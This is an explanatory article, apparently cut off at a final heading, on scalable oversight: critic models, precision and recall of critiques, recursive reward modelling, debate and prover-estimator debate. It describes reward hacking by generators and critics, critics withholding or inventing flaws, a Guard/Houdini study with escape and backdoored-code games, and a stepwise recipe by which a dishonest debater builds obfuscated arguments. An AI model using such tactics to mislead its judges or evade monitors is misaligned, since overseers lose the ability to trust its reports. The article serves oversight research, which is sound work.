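# Trusting AI critics: critiques of critiques, debate, and collusion between critic and generator

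## What a critic model does, and how it can mislead

A critic model is a language model that reads another model's work and describes the flaws it finds. Developers use critics on code, mathematical proofs and long answers to open questions, where the people responsible cannot check everything themselves. Using critics is part of scalable oversight, a branch of AI safety research on how a weaker overseer, human or machine, can reliably supervise a stronger system. A critic is useful only if its reports deserve trust, and it can mislead by what it reports or leaves out.

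*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collected 888 proofs written by language models and had mathematicians with doctoral-level training check them step by step. In one, a model had to show that, among all smooth closed curves enclosing a given area, the circle has the shortest perimeter. It showed that a shortest curve must bend equally at every point, and at step 9 it concluded that the circle is the shortest. The conclusion is true, but the argument establishes only that if a shortest curve exists, it is a circle, without showing that one exists. The same reasoning would prove that 1 is the largest positive whole number, since every other one has a square larger than itself and so can't be the largest. The mathematicians marked step 9 as a fatal error. They classed another error, at step 5, where the proof mixes up two sign conventions, as easy to repair.

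The model that wrote this proof is the generator. A critic would be a second model, or a second copy of the same one, that reads the proof and ideally points out that step 9 assumes a shortest curve exists. The judge is the person or model that reads the proof and the critique and gives the final verdict. With a good critique, the judge can check one step for one specific problem, which is far less work than auditing the whole proof. If the critique doesn't include enough evidence to evaluate its claim, the judge has to take the critic's word. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) defines a critique as a claim together with a "witness", such as a counterexample or a failing test, that is enough for a judge to evaluate the claim.

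### Why people need critics

People struggle to spot every bug in a codebase or every factual error in a long essay (OpenAI, *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws*, 2022). Careful checking is also slow. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), contractors with a median of five years' Python experience took about fifty minutes to review each piece of code ChatGPT had written, and still caught fewer of the bugs planted in it than a critic model did. By October 2025, OpenAI's automated code reviewer was handling more than 100,000 proposed code changes a day from outside the company (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, 2025). At fifty minutes each, reviewing that many changes would take roughly ten thousand people working full time.

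Research is going the same way. In The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero*, the mathematician Terence Tao describes a world in which people can generate thousands of theories for a scientific problem and the bottleneck is verifying them. In mathematics, a computer can verify a proof written in a language such as Lean, which lets it check every logical step. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of the company's model Claude. The proof runs to about 17 million lines of Lean, too many for any person to read, but Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that Lean's checker confirmed it within a day. Most work has no such checker. Lean can't check a medical answer or a research report, and a program's tests catch only the faults that someone thought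 to test for.

### Training on a judge's verdicts

A judge's mistakes do more damage when developers train a model on its verdicts. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many outputs, a judge scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. Training acts only on the score, so if a judge accepts work that looks right but is wrong, training reinforces it as much as correct work. The wrong work may also be easier to produce. The model can then earn reward by exploiting the judge's errors instead of doing the task well, which is called reward hacking. This can happen without the model intending it.

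Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured the effect on human judges. They trained two small models, one to answer questions about long passages and one to write programs. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback, with an automatic score that imitates human ratings in place of the humans. For programs, the score was based only on whether the code passed the two easiest tests. People then had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program. After the models were trained, people approved 14 percentage points more of the programs and 6 to 9 points more of the answers, but the share that was correct barely changed. In one of the question-answering runs, people accepted 41% of wrong answers before training and 65% afterwards. Some of the trained model's faulty programs passed every test the evaluators wrote for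 them.

Those models and the scoring method are old, but *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) found much the same with a language model as judge. The researchers trained a model on medical and science questions, using a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, to check each answer against a list of criteria. The weak judge's scores kept rising while those of a panel of three frontier models levelled off. Among the medical criteria that the weak judge newly marked as met at each checkpoint, the share that all three panel models rejected rose from 39% to 65% over training. With a stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

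So a better judge reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. The hope is that critics can make a weak judge better, but a critic is also a trained model, and somebody has to score its critiques.

### Invented, missed and withheld flaws

A critic that objects to a sound step in the circle proof has invented a flaw, which wastes the judge's time or leads the judge to reject good work. Many invented flaws are exaggerations of minor issues. In tests by Kong and colleagues, GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting rejected 95 valid proofs. In 94 of those cases it was too strict, typically treating a conventional omission or a harmless choice of notation as a serious error. A critique of the critique, or meta-critique, therefore has to assess both whether the reported flaws are real and whether they matter.

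A critic may also miss the flaw in step 9 entirely. GPT-5.5 accepted 112 invalid proofs, more than a quarter of those it saw, and nearly nine in ten of the errors it missed were faulty reasoning or an incomplete argument. Scoring only its verdicts also overstated how well it found flaws. On flawed proofs it scored 73 out of 100 when only the verdict counted, but 55 when the marking also considered whether it had found the right error for the right reason, even though a rejection on poor grounds still earned half marks. A critic that rejects the circle proof over the sign slip at step 5 would be an example of such a rejection, since it reaches the right verdict but cites the wrong flaw.

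The remaining possibility is that the critic detects the gap but does not report it, which is called a withheld flaw. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) already suspected early critique-writing models of leaving relevant knowledge out of their critiques. The judge cannot tell a withheld flaw from a missed one, because in both cases the critique does not mention step 9. The two need different remedies, since a more capable critic may catch a flaw that a weaker one missed, but added capability does not help if the critic had already detected the flaw.

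In practice the line can be hard to draw. *ProofCouncil* (2026) describes a system of language-model agents working on open mathematical problems. On one problem its critic accepted a solution that human referees later threw out, because the solution relied on a technical assertion that the cited references did not prove. The researchers then showed the solution to another model, GPT-5.5-Pro. It partly identified that passage as the weak point, yet asked only for minor revisions. Whether to call the flaw missed or withheld depends on how much the model had detected, and its written verdict does not settle that. (On another problem the system's critic rejected, at every stage, a solution that the referees judged correct up to minor revisions.)

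### Precision and recall

Precision and recall measure how good a critic's reports are. Precision is the share of reported flaws that are real, and recall is the share of real flaws that the critic reports.

Suppose a piece of work contains 100 real flaws, and a critic reports 50, of which 40 are real and 10 are invented. Its precision is 40/50, or 80%, and its recall is 40/100, or 40%. A meta-critique then removes 9 of the 10 invented ones, leaving 41 reports, 40 of them real. Precision rises to 40/41, about 98%, but recall stays at 40% because the corrected list still omits the 60 real flaws that the critic missed.

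Further checks of the same list cannot raise recall. A perfect meta-critique would bring precision to 100% and leave recall unchanged, and a careless one that struck out real flaws would lower recall. Whoever writes the meta-critique may find new flaws by going back to the work, but they would then be doing a second critic's job, with the same difficulties. You also can't tell from precision or recall whether the critic missed the 60 flaws or withheld them.

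Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) describe a form of reward hacking by a critic in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. Their critic listed the issues in a proof and then scored the proof 0, 0.5 or 1, and they rewarded it according to how close its score came to an expert's. On a flawed proof, it could therefore get the full reward by giving the right score and listing problems that did not exist. They trained a second model to grade whether the listed issues were real and justified the score, and multiplied the reward by that grade. The average quality of the critic's analyses, as graded by the second model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores for the proofs became no more accurate. To catch more real issues, they ran the critic many times on each proof. This helps with flaws the critic sometimes misses, but would do little if the critic withheld a flaw on every attempt.

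High precision with low recall also turns up in products. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested automated reviewers on 174 code changes, each of which had introduced one known defect. Google's commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, found 8.1% of the defects, though 78% of its comments were useful. The best systems found about a third of the defects. These figures only approximate precision and recall, since "useful" includes suggestions about style and a code change may contain defects that nobody has labelled. Still, a programmer who saw only Gemini Code Assist's comments would have had good reason to think well of it, because the comments don't show how many defects it missed.

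Developers sometimes choose this balance on purpose. Trębacz and colleagues accepted somewhat lower recall for OpenAI's code reviewer because programmers stop using a tool that raises too many false alarms. They wanted each reported finding to maximise

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

This sum leaves out any flaw the reviewer doesn't report. They also warn that teams may come to treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety.

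Recall is harder to measure than precision. A person can estimate precision by checking whether each of the critic's reports holds up. Estimating recall requires knowing which flaws the critic missed, and that takes ground truth, a correct answer known independently of the models and the judge. McAleese and colleagues got theirs by having contractors insert bugs into code and record them, partly because people may struggle to spot the important issues that a critique misses. No such record exists for work that nobody has already checked.

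### Who checks the checker

A critic can be wrong, so something has to check it, and that checker can be wrong too. Yampolskiy (2016), in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, traces this regress through the literature on mathematical proof. Each added check makes an error less likely, but no number of checks gives certainty, and the last checker is typically a single human whose own workings nobody can verify. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) makes the same point about AI systems that oversee other AI systems, stating that any finite chain of overseers ends with one that is uncertified.

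These arguments are about certainty, which nobody running a code review expects. In practice, the important question is how much each further check adds, and that depends heavily on whether the checkers make the same mistakes. People trust Lean, for example, partly because programmers have written its core checker several times in different programming languages, so a bug in one version is unlikely to recur in another.

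There are three main responses to the problem that every critic model needs a checker of its own. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) propose in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* that checking gets easier at each level, so a person who could not judge the work may be able to judge a critique of a critique of it. Advocates of debate, in which two models argue for opposing answers before a judge, expect each model to expose what the other hides. Others suspect that a critic built from the same model as the generator may not report flaws it finds, or may side with the generator.

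## The view that checking gets easier at each level

Checking a piece of work usually takes less effort than producing it. Some researchers hope to use that gap repeatedly, with AI assistants that help people check the next, more capable assistant, until people can supervise work they could never judge alone. Jan Leike (2022), in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, made the case while working on OpenAI's alignment research. One of his examples is NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. He estimates that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and about twelve to review, yet separate committees reach the same decision on 77% of papers. (This is less impressive than it sounds. The conference rejects about three papers in four, so two committees choosing at random at that rate would agree more than 60% of the time.)

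If evaluation is easier than generation, a person with an assistant about as capable as the generator has an advantage over the generator. Leike doesn't expect this to work indefinitely. It only has to work long enough for people to supervise AI systems doing a large share of alignment research.

### Recursive reward modelling

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, described the procedure in detail. It starts from ordinary reward modelling, which trains a model on scores from a second model (the reward model) that has learned to predict people's feedback on the outputs. This works only where people can evaluate the outputs. Recursive reward modelling extends it with a series of models, A1, A2, A3 and so on:

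1. People train A1 on a task whose results they can evaluate unaided. The task is to help evaluate the kind of work that A2 will do.
2. They train A2 on its own, harder task. A1 helps them evaluate the results, for example by summarising them or solving a smaller problem that the person has carved off. The person still gives the feedback.
3. A2 then helps them evaluate A3's work, and so on.

Suppose the final task is to write a fantasy novel. Giving feedback on each attempt would mean reading a whole book, so assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. Each of these jobs is easier than writing a novel, and most educated people could do them. If the final task is to write a research paper, the assistant is a critic that checks whether the experiments were sound and accurately reported.

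The argument that the last model is trustworthy works like a proof by induction. If A1 is trustworthy, and a trustworthy assistant at one level always leads to a trustworthy model at the next, then every model in the series is trustworthy. Leike and colleagues say that reward modelling therefore has to work at each level, so that the model learns what people want accurately enough. Evaluation also has to be easier than generation, so that each assistant has a simpler and narrower task than the model it helps to evaluate. They concede that evaluation is not easier for some tasks, such as yes-or-no questions, where giving an answer takes no more effort than judging one, but they expect it to be easier once people also ask for an explanation.

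The evaluation also has to cover every aspect of the work that matters. If the novelist's assistants check plot and grammar but not plagiarism, a well-plotted copy of someone else's book earns as much reward as an original one. Leike and colleagues suggest that one model could propose how to divide up the evaluation while another points out what the proposal omits, but the second model is also a critic and can miss things.

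Finally, mistakes must not grow from one level to the next. Leike and colleagues left open whether this would happen, and stressed that their research direction might fail. Eight years later, *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) still considered it too early to rank recursive reward modelling against debate and other methods for overseeing AI agents in real use.

### Hard to find, easy to confirm

Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems need, makes the gap between generating and checking precise. Suppose a generator claims that no route through a network of 1,000 towns visits each town exactly once and returns to the start. A critic can refute this by giving such a route. Finding one may take an enormous amount of computation, but a judge can confirm the route by following it once and ticking off the towns.

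Problems that a computer can solve quickly belong to a class called P, and those whose solutions it can check quickly belong to NP. Most computer scientists believe that NP is the larger class, though nobody has proved it. In an appendix, Saunders and colleagues compare a person to a computer limited to quick calculations and a model to one without that limit, and ask what the person could reliably train the model to do. A model trained only on people's demonstrations learns only what they can already solve, but one trained on their evaluations of its work can learn to solve problems whose solutions they can check.

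Critics extend this by another level. People now judge critiques, and training rewards work for which no critique exists that they would recognise as valid. In logical notation, the generator is looking for work x such that

∃x ∀y φ(x, y),

which means "there is a piece of work x that stands up to every critique y". The person only has to evaluate φ, that is, to decide whether x survives the critique in front of them. With critiques of critiques the formula becomes ∃x ∀y ∃z φ(x, y, z), so that every critique y must have an answer z. Leike and colleagues point out that mathematicians can write practically every formal statement they care about with a finite number of these alternations. In principle, then, enough levels would let a person with modest abilities supervise a very wide range of work.

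The analogy depends on an ideal critic, though. "Every critique y" includes critiques that nobody has thought of, and the theory assumes the critic will find a valid one whenever it exists, but a real critic tries only a few. The analogy also assumes that people never misjudge a critique they are shown, and that every flaw can be put into words. Saunders and colleagues doubt the last assumption. People can easily tell a photo of a cat from one of a dog, for instance, but may struggle to explain why a particular cat is not a dog.

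### Critiques with a witness

*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* turns the idea into a working definition for judges with limited time. The judge, V, has a budget B, such as an hour of reading. Given a question q, an answer a and a critic's witness w, the judge returns one of three verdicts: upheld, rejected or unresolved. A critique is valid if

Check_V(w; q, a, B) = upheld.

The definition requires that the judge never uphold a false witness. It suits fields where wrong answers have witnesses that a judge can verify from a short excerpt. For the circle proof, a good witness would be the parallel argument that 1 is the largest positive whole number. A judge who knows no geometry can see within a minute that this kind of reasoning fails.

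Some work offers no easily checked evidence that it is correct. Leike's essay gives the example of a signature, which is easier to write than to authenticate. Code may be another example if people suspect it is malicious and so can't safely run it. Finding a well-hidden flaw could then be harder than rewriting the program from scratch.

A generator can also make a claim that is very hard to refute. Suppose its code works only if a certain huge number is prime. To disprove that in a debate, a critic might have to find a divisor, which can be infeasible. Leike answers that the critic can instead point out that the generator has given no evidence, and people can then throw the code away. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* has a similar rule, under which an answer fails if missing steps prevent the judge from checking it within the budget. Such a rule puts the burden of proof on the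 generator, so people also discard good work whenever the generator is right but can't show why. Leike accepts that this loss could be substantial.

### Critiques of critiques

Wen and colleagues base their proposal on applying the same reasoning to critiques. Models generate critiques too, so if checking is easier than generating, judging a critique should be easier than writing one, and judging a critique of a critique should be easier still. A critique of a long proof, for example, has already picked out the important steps. They compare this to a manager who evaluates subordinates' assessments without going through all the details.

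In Wen and colleagues' setup, critics at every level deal with the same piece of work, whereas in recursive reward modelling each new model takes on a harder task. A second-level critic receives the question, two answers and two critiques, writes an analysis and chooses a final answer. Although it has more to read than the first critic did, Wen and colleagues suggest its job may be easier because higher levels draw attention away from details and towards general principles, and because people are better at comparing two analyses than at assessing one from scratch. Their experiments support the hypothesis for human judges over two or three levels, but much less clearly for AI models.

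Even if checking does get easier at each level, it may get easier too slowly. If each level halved the difficulty, work that is 1,000 times too hard for a person to judge would need ten levels, and each level is another opportunity for error.

### How errors add up

If each of four levels holds 90% of the time, independently of the others, all four hold about 66% of the time (0.9⁴). For all four to hold 90% of the time, each would have to hold more than 97% of the time.

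Using several checkers at each level can help. If three checkers vote and each is right 90% of the time, the majority is right about 97% of the time, and all four levels hold about 89% of the time. These figures hold only if the checkers make their mistakes independently. If all three always make the same mistakes, the result falls back to 66%, and on questions where each checker is usually wrong, voting makes a wrong result more likely. Leike and colleagues allow for all the models in their scheme to be copies of one model, and treating the errors of copies as independent would be optimistic.

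The sum also assumes that adding levels doesn't change how likely each one is to hold. In practice, more levels could mean a smaller gap in ability between each overseer and the model it oversees, which should make each level more reliable. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) models this trade-off. In the paper, a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a still stronger one. Each level is a game between an overseer, called the Guard, and a model trying to evade oversight, called the Houdini.

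They rate the players with Elo scores, a system from chess in which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. If the Guard's rating in a game is G and the Houdini's is H, then

P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

A model's rating in each role depends on its general ability, which they measure with scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on models' answers. The rating is flat below some minimum ability, then rises in a straight line, and flattens again when additional ability no longer helps. To model a chain, they divide the gap in general ability into n equal steps, compute the Guard's chance of success at each step, and multiply the chances together, since a single failure breaks the chain.

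Take an imaginary game in which a Guard has a 400-point advantage over a Houdini of the same general ability, and ratings in both roles rise one point for each point of general ability. The final model is 800 points more capable than the first Guard. Their formula then gives:

| Steps | Houdini's lead at each step | Chance that one step holds | Chance that all steps hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 9% | 9% |
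| 2 | 0 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | −200 | 76% | 33% |
| 10 | −320 | 86% | 23% |

Four steps work best here, raising the chance of success from 9% to 33%. With more steps, the extra opportunities for failure outweigh the benefit of smaller gaps. Without the Guard's 400-point advantage, a single step would be best, with a 1% chance of success. So in this model recursion helps only if the game already favours the overseer, which is close to assuming that checking is easier than generating.

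Engels and colleagues then measured how language models performed in four games and calculated the highest success rate oversight could achieve when the final model is 400 points above the first Guard. The rate was 13.5% in Mafia, where villagers try to identify a hidden killer, and 9.4% in Wargames, where a monitor tries to stop a simulated AI from escaping. It was 51.7% in Debate, but a judge would score 50% by guessing. The rates generally fell further as the gap widened.

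The fourth game, Backdoor Code, is the closest to a critic's job. The Houdini hides a malfunction in a program and the Guard has to spot it. Oversight succeeded 10.0% of the time. The Houdini's rating rose faster with general ability than the Guard's did, but stronger Houdinis did better mainly because more of their backdoors worked. Their working backdoors were no more likely to fool the Guard than those from weaker models.

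These percentages are not forecasts for current systems. The models date from early 2025 or before, and they were deceptive only because their prompts told them to be. The researchers also ran only single-step games and calculated the results for longer chains. They acknowledge that in a real chain, errors at one level could make errors at the next level worse, or a later level could correct them. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that a chain of overseers will work just because each step looks manageable.

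### When a critic finds nothing

A witness can show that a flaw exists, but a report of "no flaws found" comes without one. In the example of the 1,000 towns, a critic that finds a route can show it to the judge, but computer scientists know of no way to write a short, easily checked proof for every network that has no route. The judge would have to go back to the work itself, so the argument that judging a critique is easier than writing one fails for a critique that reports no flaws.

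*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* acknowledges this asymmetry. An answer is wrong if a judge upholds a witness against it, but it may still be wrong if no critic produces one, since it has survived only these critics, this judge and this budget. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) proposes instead that a person accept a model's answer only because it has passed checks that each have a limited chance of letting a false claim through. This gives the person positive evidence, but only for claims that somebody can turn into such checks.

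Supporters of recursion can reply that no single critic has to find every flaw. Developers can run several critics on the same work and reward each one for every valid flaw that the others did not report. The judge then only has to confirm reported flaws, which is easier than deciding whether a list of flaws is complete. A critic that withholds a flaw risks losing the reward to another critic that reports it.

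*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* tested something like this by having eight models set each other mathematics questions. A question counted only if its author's answer survived critiques from all seven other models. To estimate how many wrong answers got through, the researchers had a stronger model compare pairs of unrefuted answers to the same question. In 4.2% of the 3,779 pairs, the answers contradicted each other, so at least one was wrong. The rate was 14% to 18% for pairs that included the weakest model, GPT-3.5, and at most 0.4% for pairs from the four strongest. That is encouraging, but the strongest models answered at least 96% of the questions correctly, so their critics had few errors to miss. The comparison also can't detect a mistake that both answers share.

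How much extra critics help depends on whether they overlook the same flaws. Suppose each critic reports 40% of the real flaws. If they miss flaws independently, five critics together report about 92%. Now suppose they all miss the same 30% of the flaws and miss the rest independently. Each critic still reports 40% of the total, so it looks as good as before, but five together report only about 69%, and adding more critics cannot raise the figure above 70%.

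## The view that a rival model will expose what is hidden

Debate sets a critic against the generator in a game that only one of them can win. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a way to train models on questions too hard for people to judge directly. If the critic loses reward every time it lets a flaw pass, its failure to find one is some evidence that the work is sound.

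### The rules of the game

In the simplest version of debate, two models see the same question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a person then decides which model gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so one model gains exactly what the other loses. Nobody assigns either model a false position to defend, and both may give the same answer. After training, developers can skip the debate and use only the opening answer.

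Irving and colleagues illustrate this with the question of where to go on holiday. One model answers Alaska and the other answers Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped after any of the earlier statements might have felt sure while missing an important fact. The debate therefore continues until one side has no reply that it predicts will change the judge's mind.

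If the first model switches from Alaska to Hawaii halfway through, it loses, because Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska. This rule keeps debates short, though it seems harsh. Each debate follows one line of argument, and a single sound objection is enough to win.

All this depends on it being harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues treat that as an empirical question and ran a small test with images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of each image. When the pixels were random, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. Then two players chose three pixels each, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. The honest player won 88.9% of the time if the liar had to name its false digit in advance, and 74.4% if it didn't. However, the players could not lie about a pixel, which made honesty easier to defend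 than it would be in an argument in words.

### Narrowing a false claim to one step

Counting prime numbers shows how a debate can expose a false claim. There are six primes below 16 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but suppose a generator answers seven. It must then split its count between the two halves of the range, and the critic picks the half whose count it disputes. They repeat this on the chosen half until a single number is left.

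| Range in dispute | Generator's count | How the generator splits it | What the critic disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 7 | 4 in 0–7, 3 in 8–15 | 8–15 |
| 8 to 15 | 3 | 1 in 8–11, 2 in 12–15 | 12–15 |
| 12 to 15 | 2 | 1 in 12–13, 1 in 14–15 | 14–15 |
| 14 to 15 | 1 | 14 is not prime, 15 is prime | 15 |

The judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5, and the generator loses. The judge has added a few pairs of numbers and tested one number, without counting any primes. If the count for a range is wrong, the count for at least one half of it must be wrong too, so the generator can't avoid losing by splitting the range differently. Each round halves the range, so a dispute about a billion numbers would take about thirty rounds.

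In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) imagine the same process in a code review. The critic says that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The generator traces the function step by step, and the critic disputes one step, a call to a software library. The generator cites the library's documentation. The critic answers that the live system runs a different version, so the judge only has to look up a version number.

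### What the theory assumes

With a fixed number of critiques and counter-critiques, a judge limited to quick calculations can settle the kinds of problem described in the last section. Irving and colleagues show that if the number of turns can grow with the size of the question, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a manageable amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves, where even a novice can count the final score of a game between two experts.

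The theorem assumes that both models have unlimited computing power and always make the best possible move, and that the judge, although slow, never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and list several ways practice could differ. Judges may stick to what they already believe. Training may also cycle. Both models could learn to be honest and then forget how to point out lies because there are none to practise on. One of them could then start lying again and win for a while.

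### How debate differs from a meta-critique

Unlike a meta-critique, a rival in a debate examines the work itself, and it can win by pointing out a flaw that nobody has mentioned. In the earlier example of 100 flaws, it would be rewarded for raising any of the 60 that the critic left out. Debate can also include the meta-critique, because the generator can answer the critic in a third turn and has a strong incentive to expose an invented flaw.

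But the reward does not make the critic's own statements reliable. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one model to play both generator and critic on mathematics problems. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model does the judging.) A weaker model judged each debate eight times. If six votes went to the generator, the generator received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The critic therefore gained from every vote it won, whether the solution was correct or wrong.

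Two of the researchers, Brown-Cohen and Kenton, defend this arrangement in an August 2026 post of the same title. They compare the critic to a highly motivated attorney who argues a case whatever its merits, and they accept that the critic may lie. They care only about the generator's first answer and discard the rest of the debate after training. That makes sense for training a generator, but anyone who wants to act on the critiques would still need a way to filter out invented flaws.

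The critic also has no incentive to expose something that would not change the verdict. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that there are usually many ways to win a debate with true statements, and a model can choose among them to influence the judge's beliefs about some other matter. In their mathematical model, a debater slightly biases the probabilities it reports in each round. These biases are too small to affect who wins, but the information they carry about the other matter can add up over many rounds. They explore a remedy in which the critic also checks for discrepancies that persist from round to round.

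### Obfuscated arguments

In the prime-counting debate, the critic could always identify which half contained the false count. It can't do this when the generator falsely claims that one huge number is prime, as in the last section's example. Both models can run a quick test that shows the number has factors, but not what they are. The generator divides the possible factors into two ranges and claims that neither contains an actual factor. The claim is false for at least one range, but the critic can't tell which. Whichever range the critic picks, the generator can split that range again.

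In 2020 Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, reported that dishonest debaters can often create this situation in ordinary language. They had been running debates with human debaters and judges, many of them about physics, and had already changed the rules to deal with evasive and ambiguous answers. They found no fix for what they called obfuscated arguments. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could construct one for every physics question they were studying, in roughly this way:

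1. Choose a subclaim that is probably true if your answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. It should sound like something an honest debater would say.
2. Argue that the subclaim is true and that it supports your answer.
3. Do the same for the subclaim, and keep going.

After many repetitions, the debater has either arrived at a true claim or collected enough false claims to support the wrong answer. It doesn't need to be able to identify the false claims, so the opponent can't find them by questioning it.

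The judge sees a long argument that one side calls sound and the other calls flawed, though neither can point to an error. An honest argument can look the same when a dishonest opponent insists that it contains a mistake somewhere. Spot checks hardly help, because nearly every step of the dishonest argument is also correct. If one step in 1,024 is false and the critic has to repeatedly guess which half to dispute, it will reach the false step in one debate out of 1,024 on average. The judge would need about 700 debates for an even chance of seeing the error, and could just as well read every step.

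A critic may detect that work is wrong and say so, but have no evidence that a person could check. Barnes and Christiano concluded that the original hopes for debate had been too optimistic. When models have limited computing power, people can essentially trust only conclusions that the models have the resources to verify. An expert may be justifiably 90% sure of something without being able to write out an argument that a layperson could check at every step.

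One way to avoid the problem is to give up the narrowing. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) proves that a debater arguing for the correct answer can then win with limited computing power. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form people can judge. For a large code change, according to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, they would have to document how and why every piece of the code works. Writing out the whole argument is often impossible. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the version of a computation that people can judge may be far too long for a model to produce, even when the model's own version is short.

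### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues keep the narrowing but no longer require the critic to find the error. The generator, which they call the prover, breaks its claim into subclaims as before. The critic, which they call the estimator, only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true. A debate runs as follows:

1. The generator answers the question, and the critic gives a probability that the true answer is yes.
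2. The generator says whether the critic's latest probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. The critic gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how the truth of one depends on the others.
4. The rules compare what these probabilities imply for the claim with the critic's earlier estimate. The generator gains if the estimate was off in the direction it named, and loses if it was off in the other.
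5. The generator picks one subclaim, and they repeat the process from step 2. In the last round, human judgement takes the place of the critic's probabilities.

Suppose an argument has ten subclaims that must all be true, exactly one is false, and neither model knows which. The critic says that one of the ten is false and that each is 90% likely to be true. The generator picks one for human judgement and says that 90% is too low. Nine times out of ten the subclaim is true and the generator gains 0.1, and otherwise it loses 0.9. On average it gains

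0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

So obfuscation earns the generator nothing, and the critic has defeated it without locating the error.

A dishonest critic could try the same numbers against an honest argument whose ten subclaims are all true. Whichever one the generator picks, it now gains 0.1. With 1,000 subclaims, however, the critic could put each at 99.9% and would lose only 0.001. If an argument depends on a great many subclaims all being true, then a critic can cast doubt on the whole of it at almost no cost. For this reason the honest generator's guarantee covers only arguments that are stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has a chance of at most ε of being wrong,

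P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ × ε.

Suppose an argument claims that most published studies find a drug effective, and two-thirds of them do. The majority is lost only if at least a quarter of the favourable studies are wrong. If each study has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of losing the majority is at most 4%, even if the errors tend to occur together. This argument is stable with ρ = 4, while a proof with 100 steps that must all be correct has ρ = 100.

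Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two things about a debate with d rounds. An honest generator that has a stable argument and can answer every subclaim earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, however powerful the critic is. And whatever strategy a generator uses, there is a critic that limits its average reward to

(share of questions answered correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η is a small number that shrinks as the critic uses more computation. Wrong answers therefore cost the generator reward even when it obfuscates. The original version of the main theorem contained an error, which three researchers who later joined the paper found and corrected by changing the definition of stability.

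The second result shows that a suitable critic exists, but the proof's procedure for constructing it requires the true answers, so nobody could run it. Training would have to find the critic some other way. The critic's computation also stays modest relative to the generator's only if each round has few subclaims, because the bound contains a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims, which is about a billion when q is ten.

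The protocol rejects unstable arguments. This is safe, but it also rejects good work, including most long mathematical proofs, since one wrong step can ruin them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using Lean for mathematical subclaims and debate for those that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. In a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), the post that announced the protocol, Barnes was impressed by the technical work but did not think it solved the examples from 2020, because it had always been possible to reject every argument that might be obfuscated, and the hard part was accepting the honest ones that look the same.

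A newer protocol suggests that this limit will be hard to remove. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a debate in which the generator says which subclaims are true. The critic can win at once by showing that the argument is too sensitive to small errors. Otherwise, the critic picks a subclaim at random, with odds that depend on the structure of the argument. If the generator falsely claims that two-thirds of the literature supports it when there is no majority, at least a quarter of the papers it counts as favourable are not, so each pick has at least a one-in-four chance of landing on a false subclaim. With five levels like this, the chance that a debate ends with a falsehood the judge can see is at least 1 in 1,024. With 99 papers at each level, checking everything would mean checking about 9.5 billion subclaims.

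This protocol works on each individual question, whereas prover-estimator debate works only on average. Honesty is also each model's best strategy whatever the other does. But Li and colleagues also prove that the number of queries must grow in proportion to ρ^d in any protocol that treats human judgement as a black box, using people's verdicts without any information about how they reach them, so better rules alone won't be enough for long arguments in which every step matters.

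### Both models have to try to win

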